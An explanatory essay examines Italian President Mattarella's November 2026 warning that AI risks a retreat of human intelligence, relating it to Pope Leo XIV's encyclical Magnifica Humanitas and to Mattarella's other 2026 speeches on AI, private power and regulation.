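# Mattarella's warning that AI risks a retreat of human intelligence

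## What did Mattarella say about AI at the Lateran University?

On 26 November 2026 Sergio Mattarella, the President of Italy, spoke briefly at the opening of the academic year at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. One sentence of his speech concerned artificial intelligence (AI). He called its prospects compelling in many respects but warned that people, faced with the new tools, risk a retreat (*arretramento*) from using and developing their own intelligence, even though governing those tools takes more ability, preparation and intellectual strength. He credited the warning to Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope), *Magnifica Humanitas*, came out in May 2026 and concerns AI.

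The Pontifical Lateran University is a church university with the special title "the Pope's University", according to its press release for the previous year's opening, *The Holy Father Leo XIV will attend the Dies Academicus* (2025). The Italian version, *Il Santo Padre Leone XIV presenzierà il Dies Academicus* (2025), mentions the university's research in theology, philosophy and law. Leo XIV spoke there on 14 November 2025, and the Vatican published his address as *Discorso del Santo Padre Leone XIV alla Pontificia Università Lateranense* (2025).

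In 2026 Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state and its most senior official after the Pope, took the Pope's place at the ceremony and declared the university's 254th academic year open. The fullest account of the ceremony is *Parolin pide a las universidades defender la dignidad humana ante la IA* (2026), from the Spanish-language Catholic news site InfoVaticana. Cardinal Baldo Reina, the Pope's vicar for the diocese of Rome, urged the university to reach the new generations and to "dream big". The rector, Monsignor Alfonso Amarante, described peace as above all a matter of safekeeping.

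Parolin also mentioned AI in his address. He said the present age is marked by the "pervasive" development of artificial intelligences, the growing interconnection of world events, widening ecological, political and economic imbalances, and a resurgence of thinking inspired by domination and oppression. These, he said, put human progress at risk and make the dream of a just and lasting peace fragile. In his view, universities have a duty to provide the intellectual and moral tools to understand these developments and defend human dignity. His words on AI, as InfoVaticana reported them, do not mention a weakening of human intelligence. He came closest to Mattarella's theme in a remark about study in general, when he hoped for a creative form of study, "one that does not merely collect information", as translated in Catholic Culture's *Become a reflection of God's light, Cardinal Parolin tells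 Pontifical Lateran University*.

An Italian president has little power to act on such a warning. Under the constitution he appoints the prime minister, can dissolve parliament and can send a bill back once with his reasons, but he must sign it if parliament passes it again. He cannot introduce laws or set policy, and his formal acts need a minister's countersignature. 9colonne's *Mattarella rejects emergency logic on migration condemns Val di Susa clashes* reports that he placed the office "outside daily party politics" in a speech to the parliamentary press. His remark at the Lateran therefore announced no measure and placed no obligation on any ministry. It does carry the standing of a head of state who has been in office since 2015 and whose speeches the Italian press follows closely.

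The occasion was a familiar one for Mattarella. *Interventi del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alle cerimonie di inaugurazione* collects his speeches at university openings from 2015 to 2021. At Enna, in Sicily, in December 2021, he told his hosts that he had asked the rector for the chance to offer a greeting. The news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, in *Mattarella*, used the same term for the Lateran speech, calling it a *breve saluto* (brief greeting).

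### How much of the speech was about AI

Mattarella's reported remarks dealt less with AI than with war and peace. In the transcript that the news channel Sky TG24 published in *Mattarella* (2026), the sentence about AI is just under sixty Italian words long, with a shorter lead-in about the encyclical, while a passage about war and peace is about a hundred. Sky TG24 took its headline from the passage about war and peace.

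In that longer passage, Mattarella recalled the end of the Cold War, when, he said, people deluded themselves that the time foretold by Micah, the biblical prophet of swords beaten into ploughshares, had arrived. He said nobody had then applied the principles of that prophecy firmly enough or looked hard enough for what might unite humanity. In his view, current events raise the alarm that the Pope has sounded several times about a returning will to dominate, going back centuries, and bringing "barbarism" back into relations between states. He asked people everywhere to heed it. He had warned of the same "barbarism" at the University of Trento on 11 February 2026, according to a video report by Jakhnagiev (2026) for the agency Vista, and had called making and passing on culture the most precious response to the world's difficulties.

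News outlets emphasized different parts of Mattarella's remarks. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor led with AI and quoted only his remarks on it. Catholic Culture, in its one paragraph on Mattarella, mentioned only his remarks on barbarism. The Catholic broadcaster TV2000 listed peace, human dignity and AI together, in a text that the news aggregator Zazoom reproduced as *Mattarella e Parolin alla Lateranense Tra i temi pace dignità e IA* (2026).

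In both passages, Mattarella describes a movement backwards and faults people for not applying themselves to the principles of peace after 1989 or to the use of their own minds now. This suggests that his complaint was more about human conduct than about machines.

### The sentence, clause by clause

The wording comes from journalists' transcripts, not from an official text of the Quirinale, the president's office. The transcripts match in substance but differ in details.

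Mattarella introduced AI by citing the encyclical, in which he said the Pope had drawn everyone's attention to "nuovi strumenti di conoscenza" (new instruments of knowledge). He therefore presented AI as something people use to study and learn. In the reported remarks, he did not mention jobs, weapons or surveillance.

Mattarella then praised AI, saying it offers "prospettive che per molti aspetti sono suggestive", or prospects that are in many respects compelling. Italian *suggestivo* has none of the innuendo of the English "suggestive". Italians use it to describe a landscape or an idea that catches the imagination, so "evocative" or "compelling" is a closer translation. The word describes AI's appeal, and Mattarella did not go on to name any benefit that AI had already brought.

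Mattarella hedged the start of his warning twice, speaking of "il rischio" (the risk) "di una sorta di arretramento" (of a sort of retreat). He did not say that the retreat had begun or how large it was. *Arretramento* can describe an army giving up ground or a glacier shrinking. Between the two quoted phrases, he said that His Holiness had denounced this danger "con grande rigore" (with great rigour).

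He then described the retreat as a *tirarsi indietro*, a pulling back, of human intelligence, of its application and development. *Tirarsi indietro* is ordinary Italian for backing out of a commitment. *Applicazione* can mean use, but it is also the word a teacher would use for a pupil's diligence. In two of the three transcripts, he added *ritrarsi*, to shrink back, from the new tools.

In the last clause, Mattarella said that the tools, on the contrary ("al contrario"), require "maggiore capacità, preparazione e forza intellettuale per governarli" (greater ability, preparation and intellectual strength to govern them). *Governare* can mean to govern a country or to steer a boat, so it applies as well to a student or doctor keeping control of a program as it does to regulation, which an English reader may think of first.

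The third transcript is the text that the newspaper site Quotidiano.net published with its video. That text survives in Zazoom's *Mattarella* (2026). The three transcripts differ as follows.

| Detail | Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor | Sky TG24 | Zazoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to the Pope inside the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| "But" (*ma*) before the risk | no | yes | no |
| "Of intelligence" straight after "pulling back" | no | yes | yes |
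| "Shrinking back" (*ritrarsi*) from the tools | yes | no | yes |
| Verb for what the tools demand | *chiedono* (ask for) | *richiedono* (require) | *richiedono* (require) |

"Of intelligence" and *ritrarsi* each appear in two of the three transcripts, and Zazoom's has both. Mattarella probably said both, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor and Sky TG24 cut different parts of a repetitive sentence. The difference matters little, though *ritrarsi* strengthens the impression that people are backing away by choice. The headlines distorted his meaning more. Quotidiano.net's title, as Zazoom copied it, referred to a retreat "dell'uomo" (of man), but Mattarella spoke of a retreat of man's intelligence, which is narrower and much easier to examine.

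### What the remark claims

Mattarella made the remark in a greeting, which left no room for definitions, and he did not specify what sort of retreat he feared. His phrase could mean at least three different things, although he did not draw these distinctions himself.

- Loss of skill, or deskilling, is the decline of an ability that a person already had, because a machine now does the work. A driver who once knew the city by heart follows satellite navigation for ten years and can no longer cross town without it.
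- Failure to develop skill happens when a learner never gains an ability, because a machine did the practice that would have built it. A pupil hands every essay to a chatbot and leaves school unable to construct an argument.
- Withdrawal of effort means choosing to think, check or study less while remaining able to do it. An accountant who could easily test the formulas in a spreadsheet signs it off unread.

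Mattarella's vocabulary gives some support to each reading. *Arretramento*, which suggests giving up ground once held, best fits loss of skill. "Development" suggests people who are still learning. "Application", "pulling back" and "shrinking back" all describe withheld effort, and because they make up most of the sentence, withdrawal of effort is perhaps the most natural reading. But he was speaking to a university at the start of its teaching year, which suggests he was thinking of learners. His exact nouns are weak evidence, because this was a short speech that reporters took down by ear.

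Evidence for one kind of retreat may not show whether the others are happening. To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test experienced people before and after they come to rely on a machine, and remove the machine for the second test. To detect a failure to develop skill, they have to compare learners who practised with AI to learners who practised without it, again testing everyone unaided. Neither design would detect the accountant's retreat, because the accountant would still pass a test of spreadsheet skills. To detect withdrawal of effort, researchers have to observe what people do when the tool is available and nobody requires them to check its output.

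The damage also differs in how long it takes to repair. The accountant can start checking again tomorrow. The driver will need some weeks of practice at finding the way, and the pupil may have missed the years when schools teach writing, with no earlier ability to fall back on. One kind of retreat can also turn into another, since a person who stops making the effort for long enough may lose the skill.

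All three are easy to confuse with cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a notebook or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. Someone who writes a shopping list offloads the job of remembering, but few people would call that a retreat of intelligence. A retreat is one possible result of offloading, and whether it happens depends largely on what people do with the effort they save. A historian who has a program transcribe letters so that she can spend longer interpreting them has offloaded a lot of work but retreated very little. If she also lets the program interpret the letters and stops reading them, Mattarella's word begins to fit. Figures on how many people use AI, or how often, therefore can't establish a retreat alone.

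Mattarella's last clause adds a separate claim, that governing AI demands more ability from people than they needed before. If that were true but nobody were retreating, his remark would amount to a call for better education. People could also retreat in large numbers without needing more ability to govern the technology. Many adults, for example, have forgotten how to do long division but still manage their pocket calculators well.

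The warning applies fully only where people are giving up the abilities they need to keep control. In those cases, even abilities that stayed the same would cause trouble, because they would fall behind what the tools require. Whether this happens will vary by task. Someone who asks an AI system for a draft contract and signs the result still has to recognise a bad clause, and people have mostly learned to do that by drafting contracts themselves.

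## What had Pope Leo XIV said about AI and human thought?

Leo XIV had given much the same warning before Mattarella. The closest passage is paragraph 140 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where the Pope warns of a temptation that makes thought seem superfluous just when people need it most. But the Pope mostly asks people to use AI with restraint, while Mattarella asked for more ability to govern it.

### The argument of the encyclical

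Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026 and the Vatican released it on 25 May, according to the Holy See's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution and the condition of its workers. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged at the launch that computer scientists cannot settle AI's ethical boundaries alone, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a report on the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops website.

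Leo discusses human thought mainly in two parts of the letter. In paragraphs 97 to 100 he considers what AI is and who should direct it, and between paragraphs 139 and 150 he discusses learning, schools and work. Much of the letter is about other subjects. In later speeches he has cited it on the energy and water that AI systems use (paragraph 101), autonomous weapons (197) and fair access to the benefits of innovation (161).

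Paragraph 97 states that human intelligence must guide technology. On 30 October 2026, Leo explained to AI scientists what he took this to involve, in an address the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He said that the future of AI is not predetermined, so people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and sometimes refuse them. People can have this responsibility only if they are able to guide AI, so any weakening of human judgment threatens the basis of his argument.

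In paragraph 99, Leo distinguishes AI from human intelligence. He writes that AI systems have no experience and no body. They do not go through joy and pain or mature in relationships, and they do not know from within what love, work, friendship and responsibility mean. He adds that they do not understand what they produce.

In paragraph 100, Leo turns from AI itself to the people who use it. He thinks that its ease of use encourages excessive reliance and weakens creativity and judgment. This leaves room for some reliance, but he does not say how much is too much. A translator who uses AI for the routine half of her work and works hard on the rest herself could reasonably think that his warning does not apply to her.

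In paragraphs 139 and 140 he describes a subtler harm. He says quick answers can extinguish the desire to ask questions. A person might still be able to investigate something but no longer want to. Tests of ability would not detect this change, at least at first, because people taking a test are given the questions. Leo then warns of the temptation to treat thought as superfluous.

The remaining passages concern pupils and workers. Paragraphs 145 to 147 are about schools, where the danger is largely that pupils never acquire an ability. Paragraph 150 is about the de-skilling of workers, which fits Mattarella's language less well. He describes people shrinking from new tools, but an employee whose firm hands the interesting part of the job to a machine has not pulled back from anything, because the firm made the decision. Leo cited the same paragraph in September 2026 when he spoke of surveillance,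 manipulation and discrimination, which suggests that he sees de-skilling partly as something employers do to people.

### Where the Pope and the President differ

Mattarella was almost certainly paraphrasing paragraph 140 of the encyclical, or a summary of it that someone had given him, and he represented the Pope fairly. He had just mentioned the encyclical when he said that people draw back from using their intelligence although, "on the contrary", the tools require more of it. In paragraph 140, Leo likewise says that thought comes to look unnecessary when it is most needed. Elsewhere Leo says that AI may weaken the mind, but he does not usually add that the mind now has more to do.

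The two men differ on what people should do about it. Leo usually advises restraint. On 22 May 2026, three days before the encyclical appeared, he told a conference on digital literacy that everyone, especially the young, should learn "moderation and discipline" in using such technology. The phrase, which he repeated in *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"* (2026), comes from *Inter Mirifica*, the Second Vatican Council's 1963 decree on the mass media. The Church was then thinking of cinema and television, and advice to limit exposure suits television well. Mattarella, in his reported remarks, asked for greater ability, preparation and intellectual strength, and did not ask anyone to use AI less.

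These remedies can compete for time. A law student with an evening to spend on a contract could follow the Pope's advice and draft it herself. She would get better at drafting but learn nothing about the mistakes that AI systems make in contracts. If she followed the President's advice, she might have an AI system write five versions and look for the faults in each. That would teach her something about supervising the tool, provided she already knew what a sound contract looked like. It would be sensible to start with the Pope's exercise and then do the President's, though neither man proposed a sequence.

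Leo comes much closer to Mattarella in a speech of 24 September 2026, published as *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2026). He told the scientists that the greater our power to transform the world, the greater our capacity must be to discern what serves human dignity, "to govern wisely", and to care for those who may bear the consequences. He referred them to paragraph 173 of the encyclical. Mattarella's last clause makes nearly the same argument, that stronger tools require a greater human capacity to govern them. But Leo was speaking of technology in general and turned next to climate change, and the capacity he asked for is mainly moral. Mattarella's "intellectual strength" includes knowing enough to notice when a program has got something wrong, which a conscientious person may fail to do.

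So the contrast is one of emphasis, and the Pope's October address to AI scientists complicates it. Leo made five points there: AI's future depends on human choices, machines are instruments and not persons, people must never delegate certain decisions, AI should serve the common good, and the world lacks institutions able to apply ethical principles it already knows. He called the last of these perhaps the most urgent, and the Associated Press report *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) focused on it. None of the five points was that people are thinking less, so the theme Mattarella raised at the Lateran four weeks later was missing from the Pope's most recent list.

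In his October address, Leo objected to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality, because this would obscure human responsibility and leave anyone who suffered harm facing a faceless entity. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human control that is effective, informed and responsible. He gave the example of a person whose name is put on a list of suspects or into a border-control database, and who risks being reduced to a piece of data. An official who approves each name because the system proposed it has nominal control, but can hardly be informed without understanding why the system chose that name or when it tends to be wrong. Leo's remedy is shared standards, independent supervision and clear accountability. These arrangements need capable people to run them, and Mattarella emphasized that need.

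### Leo's earlier warnings about thinking

Leo had made his fullest statement on the subject four months before the encyclical, in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*. This was his message for the Church's 60th annual World Day of Social Communications, dated 24 January 2026. In a section headed "Do not renounce your ability to think", he wrote that people who naively treat AI as an all-knowing friend or an oracle may further erode their capacity to think analytically and creatively. Over the long run, he wrote, those who choose to evade the effort of thinking and settle for "artificial statistical compilations" risk diminishing their cognitive, emotional and communication skills.

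Leo thus treats loss of skill as the result of people ceasing to make an effort, and he stresses that this is a choice. That helps to explain why he speaks so often to individuals. In the same message, he compares surrendering one's mental capacities to machines with burying one's talents, an allusion to the parable in which a servant hides the money entrusted to him and returns it intact. The servant's fault is failing to increase the money, so the image describes undeveloped ability better than declining ability.

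A month later, on 19 February 2026, he asked the priests of Rome to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. Muscles die if we do not use them, he said in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026), and the brain too needs exercise "so as not to lose this ability". Of all his statements, this comes closest to the idea of a retreat, because priests already know how to write a homily and could lose that skill. He added that a true homily takes much more than an exercised intelligence, so loss of skill was only one of his objections.

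Leo's comparison with muscles is loose, because muscle wastes fairly predictably when a person is confined to bed, while mental abilities vary more. After twenty years without practice, people can usually still ride a bicycle but usually struggle to speak their school French. Losing an ability also doesn't always mean losing intelligence. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful, because they would stop exercising their memories. The king may have been right about memory, but few readers would give up writing to get it back. Leo's analogy establishes at most that some abilities need practice. It doesn't show how quickly a given ability fades or whether anyone will need it.

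He was more precise with students when he answered questions by live video from the Vatican on 21 November 2025 for about 15,000 young Catholics at a conference in Indianapolis. He said AI may be useful for learning but told them not to ask it to do their homework, according to Reuters' *Don't let AI do your homework, Pope Leo tells US youth* (2025). Religion News Service reports that he told them to use AI in such a way that "if it disappeared tomorrow, you would still know how to think". By this standard, a student may ask a chatbot to explain a theorem a second time, if the student can then prove it alone, but may not hand in the chatbot's proof. Researchers apply a very similar standard when they take the tool away before the final test. However, a professional who could check an AI system's work but never does would pass such a test and also meet Leo's standard.

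On the same occasion, Leo said that filters and guidelines can help young people but "cannot make choices for you", according to America Magazine, a Jesuit publication. This means that no rule would be enough without a personal decision to do the work, a point on which he and Mattarella agree closely. Leo did not think this excused companies or governments, and he has repeatedly asked them for ethical rules and for controls to protect the young.

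Santa Clara University's *On AI and the ethical criteria for assessing its benefits and risks* quotes an earlier message of 2025 in which Leo worried about the effects of AI on children's "intellectual and neurological development". Speaking at the Vatican on 5 December 2025, he told a Catholic foundation and an alliance of research universities that AI affects human characteristics including critical thinking, discernment, learning and personal relationships, according to Catholic News Agency's *How can AI serve the common good and not just the powerful?* (2025).

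Leo did not mention AI in his own speech at the Lateran, a year before Mattarella's. According to the Vatican's English text, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to the Pontifical Lateran University* (2025), he complained that some people in the Church think study is useless for real life and prefer pastoral practice to theological or legal preparation. He said they risk simplifying complex matters "in order to avoid the effort of thinking" and ending in banality or rigidity. He also spoke of a spreading "cultural emptiness" and called for priests and lay people who are "prepared and competent".

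The speech bears on the warning indirectly. Ten weeks later Leo used almost the same phrase about AI when he wrote of evading the effort of thinking. He evidently regards avoiding thought as an old human failing that AI gives people a new way to indulge, and he says in the January message that individuals have always wanted the fruits of knowledge without the effort. This view of what AI has changed is modest and plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test. If people have always dodged hard thinking, finding that many students now dodge it with a chatbot does not show a retreat. One would need to know how many of them would otherwise have copied from a friend or an encyclopaedia.

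### How much evidence Leo offers

In the January message, Leo claims "abundant evidence" only for the effects of social media. He says that algorithms that maximise engagement reward quick emotion and penalise slower responses such as the effort to understand. He adds that they sort people into bubbles of easy agreement and easy outrage, which weakens their ability to listen and think critically. He is more tentative about AI, saying that reliance on it "can" erode analytical thought and that evading effort "threatens" to diminish skills. He cites no study for either statement. The message's only footnote refers to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century theologian, on the creation of human beings in the image of God.

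The same distinction applies to the encyclical. Leo discusses social media and digital devices in paragraph 141, directly after the passage that Mattarella echoed, so a reader could easily take evidence about social media as evidence about AI. But a social media feed competes for attention and interrupts whatever a person was doing, while a chatbot may have no appeal until there is an essay to write, and then it offers the finished essay. Research showing that teenagers concentrate badly beside their phones would not establish whether they write worse after a year of using AI. There has also been less time to study AI's effects on thinking. Social media had been in wide use for more than a decade before chatbots reached the general public at the end of 2022, so there could hardly be as many long-term studies of AI.

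Leo himself sometimes blurs AI with digital technology in general. In the 2025 message he expressed concern about what the use of AI might do to the intellectual and neurological development of the young. In his speech of 22 May 2026 he used nearly the same sentence, but he gave the cause as "digital technology and AI", dropped the reference to neurological development, and added physical development and spiritual wellbeing. The newer claim is safer, since few people would deny that digital technology as a whole affects children somehow, but it is less informative about AI.

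The Pope may still be right. A pope writing on morals does not have to review the research, and he can draw on long experience of what laziness does to people. But the claim that AI weakens judgment is a causal one, and evidence that the danger is real or large has to come from experiments and observation. Mattarella's remark that the Pope had denounced the danger "with great rigour" is fair praise for the seriousness of the moral argument, though it does not add to that evidence.

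### Does the warning need AI to lack understanding?

Leo's claim in paragraph 99 that AI systems do not understand what they produce is more contestable than his tone suggests. Nearly everything he finds missing in them is a matter of experience, such as having a body, suffering and growing through relationships. Even if he is right about all of it, and an AI system does not know grief as a widow does, it could still understand a proof or a clause in a lease. Teachers decide whether a pupil has understood a proof by asking her to put it in other words, apply it to a new case and find the error in a faulty version, without asking what she felt. AI systems now do all of this in many subjects, and better than most people. Anyone who still denies that they understand has to name what is missing and show that understanding a proof requires it.

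The philosopher John Searle made the best-known attempt to name it in 1980, when he imagined a man alone in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The replies are perfect, yet the man knows no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer, which works the same way, has syntax (the arrangement of symbols) without semantics (their meaning). Leo uses the same terms in the January message, where he fears that people will lose the ability to tell syntax from semantics. Critics of Searle answered that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and records. Philosophers still disagree about this.

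Leo's claim is more convincing for friendship and responsibility, the last words of his list, because understanding them may well require having had a friend or having had to answer for something. It is therefore strongest where people ask AI for personal or moral advice, and weakest in mathematics and programming, where inner experience seems irrelevant.

Most of Leo's warning holds even if he is wrong and AI does understand its subject, because the harm described in paragraphs 100 and 140 comes from missing practice. A boy who copies his brilliant older sister's homework learns nothing from it, even though she understands every line, and he might have copied less if she were less gifted. Likewise, an AI system that truly understood its subject would tempt people more and leave them just as unpractised.

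The claim that AI understands nothing matters more to the question of why a retreat of human intelligence would be bad. If the claim is true and people in a hospital or a court stop thinking, nobody there understands what is being decided, which is alarming. If AI does understand, relying on it starts to resemble relying on a good doctor, which people reasonably do all the time. Leo would then need other reasons for concern, such as that thinking is part of how a person grows, so handing it over is a loss even when the answers are excellent. This will persuade people who already value study for its own sake, but perhaps not many others.

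His other reason, responsibility, applies whether or not an AI system understands what it writes. A judge who signs a ruling drafted by such a system must answer for it to the person she sentences, and she cannot do so honestly unless she can tell whether the reasoning holds.

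## What else has Mattarella said about AI?

For most of 2026 Mattarella spoke about AI as a matter of power. In June and September he said that a few private companies controlled the technology and that governments had to regain authority over them. In November he spoke about education and the mind, first in Milan and nine days later at the Lateran. He had raised a related concern in Venice in June, when he complained in his longest speech on AI that very few people understand it.

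### Before the encyclical

Mattarella received Leo XIV at the Quirinale on 14 October 2025, seven months before the encyclical appeared. In the palace's English text, *Speech by the President of the Republic Sergio Mattarella*, he said the Pope had stirred consciences by calling for "a new humanism" in the face of AI.

In the same speech he rejected a society dominated by oligarchs, whom he described as people privileged by wealth, lack of scruples and indifference to others. He did not say they owned technology companies. He also listed new technologies, along with climate change and migration, among the changes people resist out of "fear of the unknown". So at this stage he was at least as worried about people shutting themselves off from technology as about the technology itself.

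He was milder still on 21 March 2026, in a message to a conference in Florence on work "from the Renaissance workshop to artificial intelligence". The Cavalieri del Lavoro, business leaders who hold a state honour, hosted the event. In *Il messaggio del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella*, Mattarella (2026) called creativity a distinctive mark of the Italian experience, from the crafts to industry and farming, and mentioned AI as the latest in a line of innovations.

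### June: private power and public rules

On 2 June, Italy's national day, the public broadcaster Rai aired a discussion between Mattarella and people under 35. He called AI the greatest development of our time and said that humanity stood at a crossroads over its use, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's English report (2026). He said that AI "absolutely requires rules", but that the very few companies that hold the tools reject rules and oversight.

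Mattarella argued that AI shapes people's lives, so whoever controls it affects their freedom, and that protecting freedom is the job of public authorities. If companies gain this influence and use it only for profit, he said, the result is a "privatisation of public powers". He gave no example, but a town that buys a system to rank applications for social housing might be one. By choosing how the system ranks applicants, the supplier would do part of the council's work, and voters could not remove the supplier. Mattarella wanted national and European rules and, for some matters, global ones.

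His description of the companies was too sweeping, at least by the autumn. Sky TG24's *Dibattito AI, Mattarella* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and that his rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. But Mattarella was complaining about the lack of a regulator who can overrule the companies, and a company can ask for a slower pace without accepting one.

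He gave his fullest account of AI in Venice on 17 June, at the yearly symposium of the Cotec foundations, which promote innovation in Italy, Spain and Portugal. King Felipe VI of Spain, President António José Seguro of Portugal and Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, attended. The subject was work in the age of AI. At the symposium two years earlier in Las Palmas, where he also spoke, the subject was technological sovereignty, according to *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella al XVII Simposio Cotec Europa* (2024).

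In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella, al XIX Simposio Cotec*, Mattarella (2026) said that earlier technological revolutions mostly affected manual and repetitive work, while AI acts directly on work with a high cognitive content, including information processing, writing, analysis, design, consultancy and support for decisions. This gives a reason for his warning at the Lateran that he did not give there. A foreman who uses an excavator can still see whether a trench is straight, but analysts who leave the analysis to a program lose the practice they need to judge the result.

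He also said that the division between benefits and threats recurs "cyclically" in history with each technological leap. Every great innovation, he said, had raised hopes and fears, and had brought progress when people understood its purposes and directed it towards human progress. Because of that condition, the comparison with past innovations doesn't guarantee that AI will turn out well. Earlier in the speech, he had also said that AI could affect human behaviour and social order decidedly more than they did.

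He was harshest about the very few private companies that control the new technologies. He said they were invading fields that until recently had belonged to states and treaty organisations, "starting with space". In his view, they had become so powerful that they claimed to disregard or even sweep away every rule. He doubted their legitimacy and spoke of "a new international disorder". He named no company, but his mention of space probably refers to Musk's SpaceX.

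He explained the limits he had in mind by quoting a maxim that he attributed to an Italian jurist of eight hundred years ago: *Quilibet in domo sua dicitur rex*, or everyone is called king in his own house. Mattarella said the jurist was challenging the absolute power of the states of his day. Mattarella used the maxim against companies, adding that a person is sovereign at home but not in other people's houses or in shared spaces. The comparison doesn't settle much, because companies and governments disagree about what counts as a company's own space. For example, a firm may regard its model as private property even when half a country's schools use it.

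He connected this power to inequality. He said AI largely speeds up those who already have capital, energy, infrastructure, data and advanced skills, so the gap between them and everyone else may widen, within and between countries. This danger differs from the one he described at the Lateran, because a worker could think as hard as ever and still fall behind a competitor who can afford better systems.

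Mattarella then asked the European Union to leap from stating principles to taking concrete decisions. *Mattarella all'Ue* (Bastianello, 2026), a report for the news agency AGI, has a headline about moving to "concrete rules". This is slightly inaccurate, because Mattarella called the production of rules necessary but wanted Europe to go on to put policies into operation. He said that strategies had already had ample discussion, and he told member governments to give up their timidity and stop holding back common action.

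Towards the end he said that 99% of the world's population are merely passive users of new technologies and that only a few people can understand how they work or intervene in their programming. He wanted this reversed "urgently". He gave no source for the figure, and it can hardly be exact, since many people are not online. It also combines two abilities, using a technology well and understanding or programming it. Most drivers could not repair a gearbox, yet they drive competently and know when something sounds wrong. People may likewise use AI carefully or carelessly whether or not they can program.

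### September: the Pope's birthday and the jurists

Mattarella returned to the subject on two consecutive days in September. On the 14th he wrote to Leo XIV for the Pope's 71st birthday. He said new technologies open up unprecedented possibilities but also risk endangering "la centralità dell'essere umano" (the central place of the human being) and widening social and economic disparities. Sky TG24 presented the letter as a contribution to the debate Amodei had started. The text it quotes does not name AI or refer to Amodei, and the sentence on technology follows a longer one on war, disregard for rules, injustice and climate change.

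The next day he received a delegation of jurists from the World Jurist Association and the World Law Foundation. He told them that AI and digital technologies open "extraordinary opportunities", but that innovation must stay anchored to human dignity, freedom and fundamental rights. He said that governments and international institutions needed to restore their "smarrita autorità" (lost authority) over private companies of immense financial and technological power, which operate outside any rule or public purpose. The verb *smarrire* is used for mislaying things, which suggests that states lost their authority through carelessness, much as he would later suggest that people were letting go of their own intelligence.

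According to the headline of il Giornale's *Il monito di Mattarella sull'AI* (2026), Mattarella hoped that the future would not end up in the hands of machines. The sentence quoted in the article focuses on states, which he hoped would feel a duty to hand the future to the new generations and not to machinery "che possano sottrarglielo" (that could take it from them). This is the closest he comes to presenting machines themselves as a threat. He did not explain how they might take the future away, whether by doing young people's jobs, making decisions that should be theirs or escaping human control.

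### November: the young and the universities

On 17 November Mattarella attended the opening of the academic year at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan. At the ceremony, the rector, Elena Beccalli, said that AI is in the hands of a few and that education is not a commodity, according to Famiglia Cristiana's *La rettrice della Cattolica* (2026). The magazine presents her remarks as an attack on the power of the AI giants.

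AI was only one part of an address about the common good. Nicotri (2026), in *Le storie dei laureati, la storia del Paese*, focuses on what she said about graduates, and quotes her view that the value of universities lies in "the type of society" they help to build, beyond the number of graduates they produce. This helps explain why she would mention AI and commerce together. If a few companies supply the tools students use to read, write and revise, those companies, which have customers to please, gain some influence over what a university education is.

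Her claim that AI is in few hands is fair about who builds the most capable systems, because, as Mattarella said in Venice, building them takes capital, energy and data that few organisations have. It is less true of who uses them, since millions of students have a chatbot on their phones. The Lateran warning is largely about what people do with these easily available tools.

Beccalli made almost the same point that Mattarella had made in June, but Mattarella himself spoke about young people. He said they are not "a container to be filled" but have an independent critical spirit, and that this gives universities and schools a responsibility. Plutarch made a similar comparison when he wrote that the mind needs kindling, like wood, more than filling, like a jar. According to il Giornale's report of the ceremony, Mattarella described the present as a time full of novelty and fascination but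 also of uncertainty. AgenSIR's *Università Cattolica* (2026) adds that he called the young "new wineskins", a phrase from the Gospels, and said they can change and improve the world and deserve trust.

None of these quoted remarks mentions AI, so the Milan speech should not be counted as a statement about it, but it makes the Lateran warning easier to understand. If a student's mind were a container, it would not matter much whether a lecturer or a chatbot filled it, provided the contents were correct, but if education means developing a critical spirit, the student has to do some of the work. Mattarella also told the audience on 2 June that he saw more good qualities in the rising generation than in earlier ones, which makes it harder to read him as an old man complaining about the young.

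### How the two themes fit together

His words in 2026, as published, divide as follows.

| Date | Audience | Names AI | Private power | Rules or public authority | Human ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | People under 35, on television | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 17 June | Cotec symposium, Venice | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 14 September | Leo XIV, by letter | no | no | no | no |
| 15 September | Jurists | yes | yes | yes | no |
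| 17 November | Catholic University, Milan | no | no | no | yes |
| 26 November | Lateran University, Rome | yes | no | no | yes |

The simplest explanation for the change in November is that Mattarella adapted to his audience, talking about law to jurists and about learning at universities. This doesn't explain everything, since in June he talked to young people about companies and regulation. But two speeches at university ceremonies are weak evidence that he has changed his mind about what matters most.

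The two themes also depend on each other. A law that requires a doctor to review a program's diagnosis doesn't protect patients if the doctor can no longer tell a good diagnosis from a poor one. In Venice, Mattarella wanted people to know how to govern technological change "sapientemente" (wisely), a duty that fell mainly on states and the European Union. At the Lateran, he used the same verb, *governare*, in a way that could apply to anyone.

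He had made a similar point about law in general when he met trainee magistrates on 19 January 2026. He told them that applying the law requires maturity, deep knowledge of legal sources and absolute impartiality, and cannot be merely automatic (Prima Pagina News, 2026). He was not reported as mentioning AI, but anyone applying a rule about AI needs the same qualities.

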